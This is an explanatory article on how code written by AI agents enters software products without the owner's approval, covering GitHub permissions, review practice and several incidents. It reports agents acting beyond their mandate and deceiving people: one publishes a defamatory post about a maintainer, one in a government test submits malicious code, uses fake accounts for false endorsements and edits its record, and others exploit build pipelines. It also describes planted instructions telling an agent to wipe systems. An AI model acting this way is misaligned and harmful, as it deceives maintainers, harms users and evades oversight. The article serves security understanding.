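# Agent-written code merged into products without the owning company's approval: authorisation, review and accountability

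## What does it mean for code to enter a product without its owner's approval?

Software companies keep a product's code in a repository, which stores every file and the history of its changes. The owner is the company or project that controls the repository and decides what goes out to users. Owners have accepted code from strangers for decades, mostly in open-source software, where anyone may read the code and suggest an improvement. Recently, strangers have also become able to hand the work to a coding agent, an AI system that edits code, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the mechanism as a loop in which a language model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and software carries it out and returns the result to the model, until the task counts as complete.

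A coding agent's operator is the person who runs it and sets its task. An outsider is a person with no job or mandate from the owner to change the product, or that person's agent. Normally, an outsider proposes a change, and a maintainer, whom the owner allows to accept changes, reviews it and accepts or rejects it. Sometimes code enters the product without a maintainer accepting it, or the acceptance does not amount to the owner's consent.

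### From a prompt to a user's machine

Suppose a company called Pennywell makes a budgeting app and keeps the code in a public GitHub repository. Ines, a customer, notices that the app loses the last row whenever she exports her accounts to a spreadsheet. She cannot program, so she tells her coding agent to find the fault, fix it and offer the fix to Pennywell.

The agent makes a fork, which is Ines's own copy of the repository, searches for the files that handle exports and finds a loop that stops one row early. It changes one line, adds a test and runs the tests on her computer. Up to this point only Ines could have said no, and how often she gets the chance depends on the tool. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examines the documentation of four coding agents and finds that one, Anthropic's Claude Code, asks the user before it runs a command that modifies the system.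 This prompt is on by default, but the user can remove it in the more autonomous modes.

The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can review before accepting it. Pennywell could have blocked it in advance with either of two settings that GitHub introduced in February 2026, one that turns pull requests off and one that limits them to people who already have write access (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). Pennywell has used neither, so the agent can submit its proposal, which also creates a record. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) lists five functions that a pull request combines: it groups changes for merging, gives reviewers a place to inspect them, keeps the reasons for them, records who proposed and who approved them, and lets people without write access contribute.

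Pennywell's automated tests run next. A failing test blocks the change only if Pennywell requires tests to pass before a merge. Such requirements are called branch protection, which are repository settings that block a merge until conditions are met, such as passing tests and a maintainer's approval. Farrag and Saber infer from GitHub's documentation that a repository doesn't require approvals unless somebody turns that setting on.

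Tomas, a maintainer at Pennywell, now reads the changed line. He may also have comments from an AI reviewer, an AI system that comments on, approves or blocks pull requests. Tomas can ask for changes, close the pull request or approve it. He approves and merges it, and the line becomes part of the product's code.

The steps after the merge run mostly unattended. The build pipeline, the automation that tests, packages and publishes code, often with powerful credentials of its own, gathers everything Pennywell merged that fortnight into version 4.2, which is then released to users. An owner on GitHub can name people who must approve a deployment first, but as Farrag and Saber read it, this control is also off by default, and administrators can bypass it even when it is on. People at Pennywell may still hold back the whole version after the merge, but nobody has much reason to look again at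 the line written by Ines's agent. Overnight, version 4.2 installs itself on another customer's laptop. She could have refused it by switching off automatic updates, but she had no way of knowing that it contains the agent's line.

### Permission to propose, to merge and to release

Ines needed very little access to get this far. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists what each level of access allows, and the entries that matter here are these:

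| Action | Lowest role that allows it |
|---|---|
| Copy the repository and send a pull request from the copy | Read |
| Comment on a pull request as a reviewer | Read |
| Give an approval where the repository requires one | Write |
| Merge a pull request | Write |
| Create a release or publish a package | Write |
| Merge into a protected branch with no approving review | Admin |
| Change the branch protection rules | Admin |

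Merging code requires a higher permission level than proposing it, so a company can safely let anyone propose changes. Merging and releasing require the same level, so an owner who wants one group to accept code and another to publish it must add further rules. The owner can also restrict administrators' power to merge without an approval, because branch rules can apply to everyone, including administrators, according to Microsoft's *How does GitHub organization and permissions work?*.

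Anyone can read and copy the code in a public repository and, unless the owner has restricted pull requests, propose a change to it. But an owner may publish code without wanting help with it. OpenAI publishes the code of its Codex agent but accepts no outside code there. Its reason, quoted by Treude and Baltes, is that implementation "is comparatively straightforward with the help of Codex itself". The web browser project Ladybird stopped taking public pull requests but still welcomes bug reports and testing, and *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) describes several other projects that let outsiders take part without contributing code.

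The owner of a closed repository chooses who can view it and whether those people may fork it, as GitHub's *Managing repository settings* explains. An outsider cannot send a pull request to code she cannot see. Her change can get in only if somebody has granted her access, if she has obtained somebody else's credential, or if it is part of an outside component that the company builds into its product. The line between insiders and outsiders is also less clear in companies than it sounds. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, point to contractors who deliver patches to a client's repository, vendors who maintain a connection to someone else's product, and customers whose local modifications reach the core team. They offer these as plausible extensions of what happens in open source and have not studied them in the field. Still, each of these people is authorised to make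 some changes but not others, and can be an outsider when making changes they are not authorised to make.

### Four ways for approval to be missing

Approval is missing, in the sense that matters here, in any of four cases.

- Nobody accepted the change: Ines's agent finds a Pennywell password in an old log file and uses it to write the fix straight into the product's code.
- Someone without authority accepted it: a translator whom Pennywell gave write access so that she could correct the French menus merges a change to the code that talks to customers' banks.
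- An approval is on record, but nobody can name a person who decided: an AI reviewer rates the change as low-risk and approves it, and the merge follows automatically at three in the morning.
- A maintainer accepted it on false information: the description promises a fix to the spreadsheet export, and the code also sends each user's balance to an address that Pennywell does not control.

If Tomas reads an honest pull request, understands it and merges a bug, he has shown poor judgement, but Pennywell has still approved the change.

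In several of these examples, the merge meets every condition the hosting site checks. GitHub's software can check that an account has the right role and that the owner's conditions are met. It cannot check whether Pennywell gave the translator authority over banking code unless somebody has turned that into a setting. Companies usually record such permissions in their change management, the procedure for authorising, testing, approving and recording changes. This often includes separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. The settings can stop matching the procedure without anyone noticing, because merges still go through.

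Under the *Source* requirements of SLSA, an industry standard for software integrity, the repository's owner alone determines the process for making a new version of the code and what the software is meant to do. The standard distinguishes trusted persons, whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, from untrusted persons, who may be able to propose and review changes but may not approve them. Its highest level requires two trusted persons to agree to every change on a protected branch. A fix that Tomas wrote himself would need only one colleague's review, but Ines is untrusted, so her one-line fix needs two reviewers from Pennywell. If GitHub had been set to require one approval, it would have accepted the merge with only Tomas's. If Pennywell had committed itself to SLSA's highest level, that merge would have broken its own rule.

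Conversely, a merge that no person looked at can be fully authorised. SLSA allows an organisation to grant a standing exception to a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, a program that updates outside components. The owner then approves the merges by granting the exception. This makes the third case above the hardest to judge, because the approval in the pull request looks the same whatever Pennywell meant to allow. If Pennywell deliberately told its AI reviewer to approve low-risk changes from anyone, it has arguably consented to Ines's fix in advance. If an engineer switched the feature on to save time with colleagues' typing errors, Pennywell has consented to much less.

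### What coding agents change, and what is older

Ines could not have written her fix a few years ago, because she would have had to learn the programming language, find the right file among thousands and get the tests to run. This work kept most users from sending code, and an agent now does it. Zhang and Sun describe a collaborator who asks an agent to explore an unfamiliar repository, modify many files, run the tests and open a plausible pull request in a fraction of the time a human author would need. Agents have had a similar effect inside companies. At WooCommerce, which makes software for online shops, support staff cleared more than 150 bugs from the backlog with coding agents that wrote much of the code, according to its *Bug Blitz* (2026). The staff had a mandate, but fixing the product's code had not been their job.

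Agent-written contributions can be good. Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *An AI-generated pull request that actually makes sense* (2026) describes a small, precise fix to Eve, a framework for building web services. The sender said openly that Claude had written both the fix and its test, and Eve's maintainer welcomed it. The sender had marked the pull request as a draft because they did not have the database needed to run the full tests, and it was still a draft when the article appeared.

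The second change is that code now takes little effort to produce, but someone still has to read it. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* makes this point and adds that most contributors act in good faith. By June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month, according to GitHub figures that Treude and Baltes report. Maintainers could also once learn something about contributors from the effort a contribution took. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, observe that AI disrupts the way maintainers assess a contributor's effort, competence and accountability. Maintainers could once take a tidy patch with a test as a sign that its sender understood the code, but Ines sent one and could not answer a question about it.

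Most of the ways code can enter a product without approval predate coding agents. Two examples in SLSA's *Supply chain threats* date from 2021. A contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, pushed a change that redirected funds to the contractor, and it went live and took money. In the other case, an attacker broke into the server that hosted the PHP programming language's code and planted code there, which PHP's developers removed before a release. People can also use stolen or forgotten credentials to add unapproved code without AI. GitHub warns that anyone who holds the private half of a deploy key, a credential tied to one repository, keeps the access it gives even after the organisation has removed that person.

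Careless approval also has a long history. Farrag and Saber cite work by McIntosh and colleagues on three open-source projects, which found more defects after release in components whose changes had drawn little participation from reviewers, including changes approved without discussion. This is a correlation, but it concerns human reviewers and human authors. SLSA treats unrecorded exceptions as common enough to need a rule. If an owner switches off a control and code goes in meanwhile, the owner can claim the control only from a new starting point. Agents increase the amount of code affected by all of these weaknesses, and they bring in people like Ines, who would otherwise never have tried to contribute code.

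### Four modes of AI contribution

Contributions vary in how much of the work the AI did and how much a person checked before submission. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, distinguish four modes and regard treating them as one as the most common source of error in project rules. In an AI-assisted contribution, a person writes the change with help from an AI tool and remains responsible for it. In an AI-generated contribution, the AI produces the substance, and a person reviews and submits it; the label describes where the text came from and does not imply that the AI acted independently. In a semi-autonomous contribution, an agent carries out a multi-step task, but a person controls the final submission. In an autonomous contribution, the agent opens the pull request or posts the comment without meaningful human approval of that particular act.

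The classification depends on what counts as "meaningful". If Ines's agent shows her the finished fix and asks whether to send it, and she reads the summary and agrees, the contribution is semi-autonomous. If she told it at the outset to send whatever it produced and then left it to run, the contribution is autonomous. If she clicked "yes" without reading, Manita and Amari's definitions would probably make it autonomous too, although the tool's log would record her consent. The distinction matters to owners because the usual contribution rules are written for a legally accountable person who can say where the code came from and answer a reviewer's questions.

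The mode describes what happened on the outsider's side and does not settle whether the owner approved. Tomas can knowingly accept an autonomous contribution, and a programmer who typed every character can get one merged without his noticing. Tomas also can't tell the mode from the code, since the same corrected line could have been produced in any of the four ways. Researchers have the same difficulty. *Testing with Coding Agents* counts a pull request as human-authored when it contains no detectable traces of an agent, because the record can't establish more than that. Occasionally, even the operator is unaware of the contribution. In *My AI Contributed to Open Source Without Telling Me* (kody-w, 2026), an agent's owner recounts learning of a pull request sent in his name only because someone happened to mention it, after it had been merged into another programmer's project.

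## What happens when an outsider's agent sends code through the normal contribution route?

The pull request that kody-w learned of by accident is one of four cases from 2026 in which an outsider's agent sent code to a project through the normal contribution route. Maintainers merged at least some of the code in two cases and refused it in the other two.

| Project | Date | Evidence that an agent wrote the code | Merged? | Reached users? |
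|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx and others ("Kai Gritun") | February 2026 | The account's own email | Yes, some of it | Not reported |
| Gas Town | January 2026 | A label on the pull request | Yes | Not reported |
| Matplotlib | February 2026 | Activity records and the operator's statement | No | No |
| myNetwork | July 2026 | The operator's own records | No | No |

Besides reading the code, maintainers look at what the sender has done before, whether the code works and whether anyone else vouches for it.

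### A track record built in two weeks

In February 2026 Nolan Lawson, who works for the security company Socket and maintains the PouchDB database, received an email from "Kai Gritun". The sender said it was an autonomous AI agent, offered to work on PouchDB's open problems and mentioned that OpenClaw had already merged six or more of its pull requests. OpenClaw is free software that lets people run an AI agent on their own computers and have it act across the internet.

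Socket investigated the account and found that it was created on GitHub on 1 February, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). Within two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, which led to 23 commits, or recorded changes to the code, in 22 projects. *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that maintainers merged its work into Nx, a widely used development tool, and into a popular plugin for ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. CSO Online also names a software kit from the internet company Cloudflare, but its list includes both successful changes and ones that maintainers were still considering.

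The maintainers knew what the code did. It met their standards, and the agent answered their technical comments and refined its submissions. They could not tell from the profile that the contributor was an agent, because neither the GitHub page nor the account's business website mentioned it. Lawson found out only from the email.

Nobody has identified an operator, so it is not known whether a person picked the projects or read the code before it went out. Apostol describes the whole campaign as running without human intervention, but the technical evidence in the article does not establish that. The email's header named a Mac mini, which fits an agent running on somebody's home computer but does not show how closely that person was watching.

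It is hard to say that approval was missing here, because the maintainers accepted fixes that did what the descriptions promised. But if any of the 22 projects required contributors to disclose that an AI wrote their code, its maintainer made the decision based on false information.

Socket was more worried about what the account could do next. The account was already using its merged pull requests as references to sell help with OpenClaw. Socket calls this reputation farming, which means producing activity to look trustworthy. The company compares it with the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a data compression tool, in which a contributor using the name Jia Tan spent years earning trust and then planted a backdoor. Socket thinks an agent could now build the same reputation far more quickly.

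The comparison with Jia Tan only partly holds. Jia Tan earned trust inside one project and later attacked it. Kai Gritun had about one commit per project, which makes an impressive profile, but no maintainer had much experience of working with it, and neither article reports that any project gave the account write access. About three-quarters of the repositories it approached had merged nothing from it when Socket counted, although some of those pull requests were only days old. Each merge is good evidence that one maintainer found one change acceptable. A record of many merges would once have suggested a person who had put in months of work and had something to lose, but an agent can now produce that record in a fortnight.

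### A real person's name

Gas Town, a program by the software engineer Steve Yegge, coordinates several coding agents at once. On 25 January 2026 the project merged a pull request from kody-w's account that added a dark colour theme, in 338 lines across six files. kody-w's second post about the episode, *Claude Code Can Fork, Branch, Write Go, Test, and Submit PRs* (2026), reconstructs the steps. Claude Code copied the repository, worked out how Gas Town was organised, wrote the theme and some tests, and opened the pull request with the GitHub credentials already stored on his machine. The pull request's description included the words "Generated with Claude Code".

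kody-w does not know what prompted the agent to act. He guesses that something came up while he was using it on his own project, a social network where 100 AI agents post and comment, and that it then tried to fill a gap it had noticed in Gas Town. He offers no log of the session. He also says his fork was created on 26 January, the day after the merge, although the change supposedly came from that fork. A difference in time zones might explain the discrepancy, but he says that the timeline "reconstructs cleanly" and does not mention the problem. The claim that nobody asked for the change therefore depends on his word.

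If his account is right, the owner properly approved the change, but the sender never did. Gas Town's maintainers accepted a correctly labelled change that worked as described. The man whose name was on it had not decided to send it, had not read it and does not work professionally in Go, the language it was written in. kody-w thinks that the project's review and approval steps "worked exactly as designed", and he has a point about the code itself. But a maintainer who sees a named account will usually assume that somebody behind it can explain the change and help if it breaks. The label could not correct that assumption, because it disclosed only that an AI had written the code, which is equally true of a change that a person has read line by line before sending.

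How much this matters depends on what the maintainer wants from contributors. kody-w doesn't say who reviewed the theme or how. Yegge writes in *Vibe Maintainer* that in the following months he was heading towards 50 contributor pull requests a day across Gas Town and a second project. By then the two projects had received over 4,000 and merged more than 2,300. In a passage that skybrian quotes, Yegge describes his general practice. He reviews every pull request, accepts most of them and tries to repair faulty ones himself, because sending them back would delay useful fixes by days or weeks. A maintainer who works this way does not need to be able to reach the sender.

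He also has very little time to find out who the sender is. A summary of the same essay by ericfode, in *Vibe Maintainer*, puts human oversight at 15 to 20 hours a week, with simple bug fixes and documentation changes handled automatically every two hours. At 50 pull requests a day, that comes to about three minutes each. The dark theme may have had more human attention in January, when the project was newer.

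### Code that works

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun sent it a pull request that was meant to make a small part of it faster, by a claimed 36% according to Notebookcheck. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, worked out that the sender was an AI agent and closed the pull request. Willison (2026) points to one clue, a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile, which is a habit among OpenClaw users. Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in any new code and to show that they understand it.

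The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. The post blamed the rejection on prejudice and insecurity, drew on his past contributions and on personal information from the web, and presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh later collected the GitHub activity of the agent's account and found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. He takes this as good evidence that the agent was acting on its own at the time. But the records cover only GitHub, so they can't rule out a private message from the operator.

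The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. They had set the agent up as a "social experiment" and told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, open pull requests, manage its own schedule and keep a blog. When it reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. They said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it in advance. After learning of the angry reactions, they told the agent to "act more professional" but left it running. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* adds that the operator apologised to Shambaugh.

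This statement is the main source for what the operator knew, but it is weak because the operator is anonymous and had good reason to play down their part. In one line, they write that they "did tell it what to say", although the surrounding lines suggest they left out a "not". They also published the file that set the agent's personality, which included the instruction "Don't stand down". Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was only pretending to be an AI. The account has since been inactive.

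The agent's main complaint was that Shambaugh had judged the sender and ignored the code. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its blog.

Shambaugh answers that matplotlib wanted more from the task than faster code. He had found the possible improvement himself, measured it, written up the solution and labelled it as a good first task for newcomers. This took him longer than making the change would have, but he did it so that a beginner could learn how the project works on something small and perhaps stay. An agent that takes the task wastes that effort. The maintainers then reconsidered the idea and decided that the gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running the code, so they would not have merged the change from anyone.

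A reader who commented under his post objected that these two reasons conflict. The reader argued that a human beginner would also have been annoyed to do the work and then see it refused, and that Shambaugh could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the change on performance grounds. The objection has some force, because the project had advertised a task it turned out not to want. Another reader replied that a beginner would still have learned something from the feedback. The maintainers did not need to find a fault in the agent's patch to decide against it. Even if a patch passes its tests and runs faster on the sender's computer, the project may not want to maintain it for years.

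### A second opinion

Unlike in the other cases, the code in the fourth was malicious. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced AI models can do. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers a test from 25 to 28 July in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. In the most serious run, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model treated a real open-source project as connected to the challenge and sent it a pull request that looked like a bug fix but contained malicious code. The maintainer rejected the pull request, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

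Reuters (2026) later identified the project as myNetwork, a network-scanning program, and the person who exposed the attempt as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas. After being turned down for more than 20 internships, Demir was looking for projects to help with to improve his CV when he noticed the malicious code and posted a public warning.

The agent denied it and used a second account, under the name of an invented German engineer, to say that an independent user had reviewed the code and found it safe. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification", according to extracts from AISI's technical paper that Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent also emailed the maintainer under false names to press for the merge.

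Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess" himself and he thought he was arguing with a human. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) recounts that he ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him assess it. The check confirmed his suspicion, but the agent briefly gained access to the isolated environment. The maintainer agreed with Demir and closed the pull request "for security reasons".

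AISI, which operated the agents, had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Nobody had told the agents to deceive people or told them not to. AISI did not know what they were doing until 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and it stopped every run within an hour. It had no monitoring that could have blocked individual actions during a run.

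These conditions make it hard to judge how often something similar would happen elsewhere. Agents went beyond the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued came from Mythos 5. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think the challenge had no permitted solution, but agents also went beyond the limits in runs with correct instructions. AISI can't say for certain when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

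The maintainer saw comments from two accounts that the code was safe and from one that it was dangerous. Following the majority would have meant accepting the malware. A second opinion is useful when it comes from a different person who has examined the code, and a GitHub account doesn't prove either condition. The record of the discussion was also unreliable, because the agent later edited its earlier activity to make it appear harmless.

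Demir was a stranger with no more standing in the project than the invented engineer. His warning was worth more because he made a specific claim about the code that anyone could test. AISI credits human review with stopping the change but says that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". In this case, much of the vigilance came from Demir, who had no duty to take part. It is unknown whether the maintainer would have found the malicious code without him, and Reuters could not reach the maintainer.

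### Knowing the sender and checking the code

In *UK Cyber Test*, a Socket article about the AISI case, Gooding concludes that an agent can now generate and coordinate the signals that maintainers rely on, including a contributor's history and feedback from the community. People could fake these before, as Jia Tan did, but an agent makes this much easier, and one operator can run several identities at once. However, none of the four cases shows an agent earning a project's trust and then using it to get harmful code merged. Kai Gritun's reputation helped to sell services and led to no known attack, while the Mythos 5 agent attempted an attack with accounts that had little or no reputation.

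Jazzband, a group that maintained Python projects, used to let everyone who joined write directly to its code. It announced its closure in March 2026. Its founder Jannis Leidel, whom Willison quotes, wrote that the group had been designed for a world where the worst case was somebody merging the wrong pull request by accident, and that open membership was no longer safe amid a flood of AI-generated submissions. Joining had always been weak evidence of good intentions, but it was enough while few people had a reason to abuse the access it gave them.

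There are two broad responses to this. Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents and make them traceable to their operators, because at present someone who runs a harmful agent can stay anonymous and face no consequences. Eugene Neelou, head of AI security at Wallarm, told CSO Online that projects should stop guessing at contributors' intentions and rely on controls that a machine can verify, such as records of where code came from. Wallarm and Socket are both security companies with a commercial interest in such controls, but the four cases give Neelou's position some support. Gas Town's contributor was a real, traceable person, but the maintainers could not tell from that whether he had checked the code. Tracing helps after something has gone wrong, when somebody has to answer questions or pay for the damage.

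Checking code takes time, and maintainers of small projects have the least to spare. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that low-quality AI submissions were mostly going to the most popular projects, which have more people to handle the submissions. James Ranson, who maintains a smaller project called Trickster, told Axios that he and others like him were "just praying that we don't become the next target".

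## How does an outsider's code get in when nobody at the company accepted it?

The maintainers of matplotlib and myNetwork could refuse an agent's code because it needed their approval before it could be merged. Some code can get in without approval, because GitHub lets an account or program change a repository if its credential carries the right permission. Anyone who holds the credential can use it. The credential is often a token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password.

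An outsider can get such a credential in three ways. They can steal it from someone who is meant to have it, keep one that the owner gave them as a contributor and never withdrew, or submit code to a build pipeline that lets outside submissions use the pipeline's own credentials.

### Build pipelines with too much power

When Ines's agent opened its pull request, Pennywell's automated tests ran before Tomas had read any of the code. This saves him from reviewing changes that fail. But testing the code means running a stranger's code on a machine Pennywell controls.

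This is reasonably safe if the machine holds nothing worth taking. But if Pennywell lets the test run use the credentials the pipeline needs for other jobs, such as updating files, a malicious pull request can change the product's code while it is still waiting for review. If Tomas rejected the request an hour later, that would not undo the change.

### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant made by Amazon Web Services (AWS). Programmers can use it through an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, and AWS keeps the extension's code in a public repository. An outsider got text into that repository on 13 July 2025, according to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*. The text was a set of plain English instructions for an AI agent to return the programmer's computer "to a near-factory state" and to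 delete files and cloud resources.

AWS released the text to users on 17 July in version 1.84.0. Jacobs writes in *Amazon's AI coding assistant exposed nearly 1 million users* that this version went to nearly a million people. That figure is probably the extension's whole user base, and fewer people may have installed this version. AWS learned of the problem on 23 July, when security researchers reported it, and issued a clean version within about a day.

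The press and AWS differ on how the hacker got in. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the first press report, says the hacker claimed to have simply submitted a pull request and then planted the text. mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025) adds that the pull request came from a random account, and suggests that a badly configured workflow or poor permission management was the cause. Jacobs writes that the hacker inserted the text after the pull request was accepted, which would mean somebody at Amazon let the hacker in.

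AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an overly permissive GitHub token in the configuration of the extension's build service. The attacker used the token to write the text into the repository, and the release process then automatically included it in the extension. The update doesn't mention a pull request or anyone who approved one.

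The hacker's claim and AWS's explanation are compatible if the pull request was only a way to reach the token. Neither supports Jacobs's statement that somebody accepted the pull request. AWS's explanation is the better evidence on this point, since the company could examine its own systems and the explanation is unflattering. If AWS is right, no maintainer was asked to approve the text, so none made a bad decision about it.

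AWS changed its description of the harm over two days. In its first bulletin, on the evening of 23 July, AWS said researchers had reported that an unapproved modification "was attempted". It added that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users", according to a copy of the original text from AWS. By 25 July, AWS had acknowledged in the bulletin that it distributed the malicious code with the extension. A syntax error had stopped the code from running, so it had changed nothing in customers' systems. AWS still told users to remove every copy of version 1.84.0, including any versions that other people had built from it.

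The hacker gave a different reason for the failure. In an email quoted by SC Media, they called the text "a wiper designed to be defective" and said they wanted to see whether Amazon would publicly admit to bad security. Nobody else can tell whether the mistake was deliberate. In either case, a flaw in the attacker's code protected Amazon's customers after Amazon's own checks had failed to stop the code. McLaughlin's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* reports that AWS said no customers lost data, and none of the press accounts names anyone who did.

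The token should not have had write access to the repository, and somebody should have compared the release with the changes that maintainers had approved. The text was in the repository for four days before the release, so there was time to find it. It is not known whether the hacker used an agent to help write it.

### An agent that tried many pipelines

In late February 2026 a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched one project after another for similar weaknesses. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That description is the main evidence that an agent did the work, and nobody has named the account's operator.

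InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* reports that the account ran its code in the pipelines of five of the seven repositories it targeted between 21 and 28 February. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper count 16 pull requests and two bug reports or feature requests, with activity in nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March. The two periods overlap by two days, so both counts may be incomplete.

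Hamsen and his co-authors work at Datadog, a monitoring company that was one of the targets, and they published the time of each step. The first pull request arrived at 05:26:25 UTC. Datadog's pipeline tried to run a command from it 17 seconds later, but the command failed. Datadog's AI system for screening changes for malicious code raised an alarm 16 seconds after that. The account sent a second pull request 18 minutes later, and this time the command worked. Just over two minutes after opening it, the account had written a harmless change to a new branch, a separate line of development within Datadog's repository.

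The pipeline ran before anyone could review anything, so no maintainer could have prevented this by reviewing more carefully. It had permission to write because it also updated some files automatically. Rules that Datadog applies to all its repositories prevented further damage. Nobody can write directly to a main branch, where the product's code is kept, and automated programs can't create or approve pull requests. The outsider's change therefore reached Datadog's repository but never its product.

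Trivy, Aqua Security's security scanner, suffered much more damage. InfoQ reports that the account obtained a token from Trivy's pipeline and 19 minutes later was writing changes directly to the repository without review. It deleted 178 releases, made the repository private and pushed a suspicious Visual Studio Code extension. Trivy's pipeline, like Amazon's, had exposed a powerful credential to outside code.

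The underlying mistake is much older than coding agents. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted by InfoQ, compares it with long-known flaws that let a website treat a visitor's input as a command. But an agent can keep trying with little effort from the attacker. The account used a different method on each target and spent 18 hours refining its attack on one of them, a popular list of software written in the Go language. Hamsen and colleagues conclude that agents make it easier for attackers to experiment and give security teams more to deal with.

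### Todoist, November 2026

Doist makes the to-do list app Todoist. An attacker began using a stolen credential for the system that holds Doist's code at 14:04 UTC on 22 November 2026, according to the timeline in *Todoist : une cyberattaque expose les données de milliers d’utilisateurs* (Lazzaroni, 2026).

The attacker altered workflows, the files that define what the build pipeline does, in three repositories. Anyone who can change a workflow may be able to make the pipeline expose its credentials, and the attacker collected several this way. One gave administrative control over Doist's employee sign-in system. On the morning of 23 November, the attacker used it to change an employee's login settings, then entered Doist's cloud systems through that employee's account. By 9:08 the attacker could query customer databases and run commands on the live service.

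At about 12:45 the attacker downloaded a file containing the email addresses, account creation dates and password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords) of roughly 6% of Todoist's users. These users had not changed their passwords for more than ten years, so Doist still stored the hashes in an old format that makes simple passwords easier to guess. Doist has published only the percentage, but Faisal (2026), in *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits*, puts the number at about three million of more than 50 million users.

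The attacker also searched some customers' tasks and comments for passwords, access keys and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. This affected about 0.001% of users, or around 500 people if Faisal's total is right. The attacker took Outlook email information from a similar share of users through a Todoist add-in, and took tokens for Todoist or the messaging service Slack from about 0.003%. Faisal (2026), in *Todoist Confirms Data Breach*, notes that these percentages describe different groups and should not be added together. Some of the searches were for credentials to GitHub and to AI companies' services, so the theft at Doist could have given the attacker access to other owners' repositories.

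Doist's monitoring detected an unexpected administrator account at 17:01 on 23 November, almost 27 hours after the attack began. The company then removed the attacker's access, and later disabled the affected users' passwords and signed them out, as Todoist's *known issues* page confirms.

Doist reported on 24 November that it "found no changes to application code" and had not established how the attacker obtained the first credential, according to SafeinAI's *Todoist says an attacker copied sign-in details from some older accounts* (2026). The summary of Fadilpašić's *Todoist confirms data breach* (2026) states that an employee lost the credential, which goes further than Doist did. Amir Salihefendić, Doist's founder and chief executive, later said the leading theory was a compromised employee device, but this is unconfirmed.

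Salihefendić wrote on X on 28 and 29 November, as Faisal reports, that the attacker's changes had gone through Doist's AI reviewer, which treated them "like completely normal PRs" (pull requests). He said his team had not given the reviewer enough guidance to look for attempts to send data out of the company. Doist added a check for this on the evening of 24 November, the day after it locked the attacker out.

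He also said that a junior developer would have raised the alarm, but nobody can test this now. He considered it a more basic problem than the reviewer's mistake that the pull requests came from a trusted developer's account. A junior developer would have seen the same trusted name and might have been reluctant to question it. Whatever the reliability of AI reviewers in general, this one was not looking for theft, whereas Datadog had built its screening system to detect it.

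It is not known whether a person at Doist also approved the changes. *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2* (Prasad, 2026) described the reviewer, Doistbot, less than three weeks before the attack. Doist built it to complement human reviewers, who had become a bottleneck as the number of pull requests grew. It was doing about 4,500 reviews a month. The description suggests that people were still supposed to review code, but it does not show that anyone read these three sets of changes.

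Nor is it known whether anyone merged them. An account with write access can sometimes make a pipeline run an altered workflow before a merge, and Hamsen and colleagues recommend settings that keep credentials out of reach when this happens. The missing approval at Doist could therefore be any of three kinds:

- If a colleague read the changes and accepted them as a trusted developer's work, a maintainer approved them on false information.
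- If the AI reviewer's verdict was enough, an approval may be on record although no person decided.
- If the workflows ran before a merge, nobody accepted them.

One stolen credential was enough to alter a workflow, which had access to credentials that controlled far more than code. Doist has since reduced the permissions of its automated workflows, according to Lazzaroni. Nobody has said whether an agent wrote the changes.

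Some Todoist users lost private data, even though the attacker's code changed only the pipeline and so never reached them. Amazon did send an outsider's text to its users, but apparently did them no harm.

### Other stolen credentials

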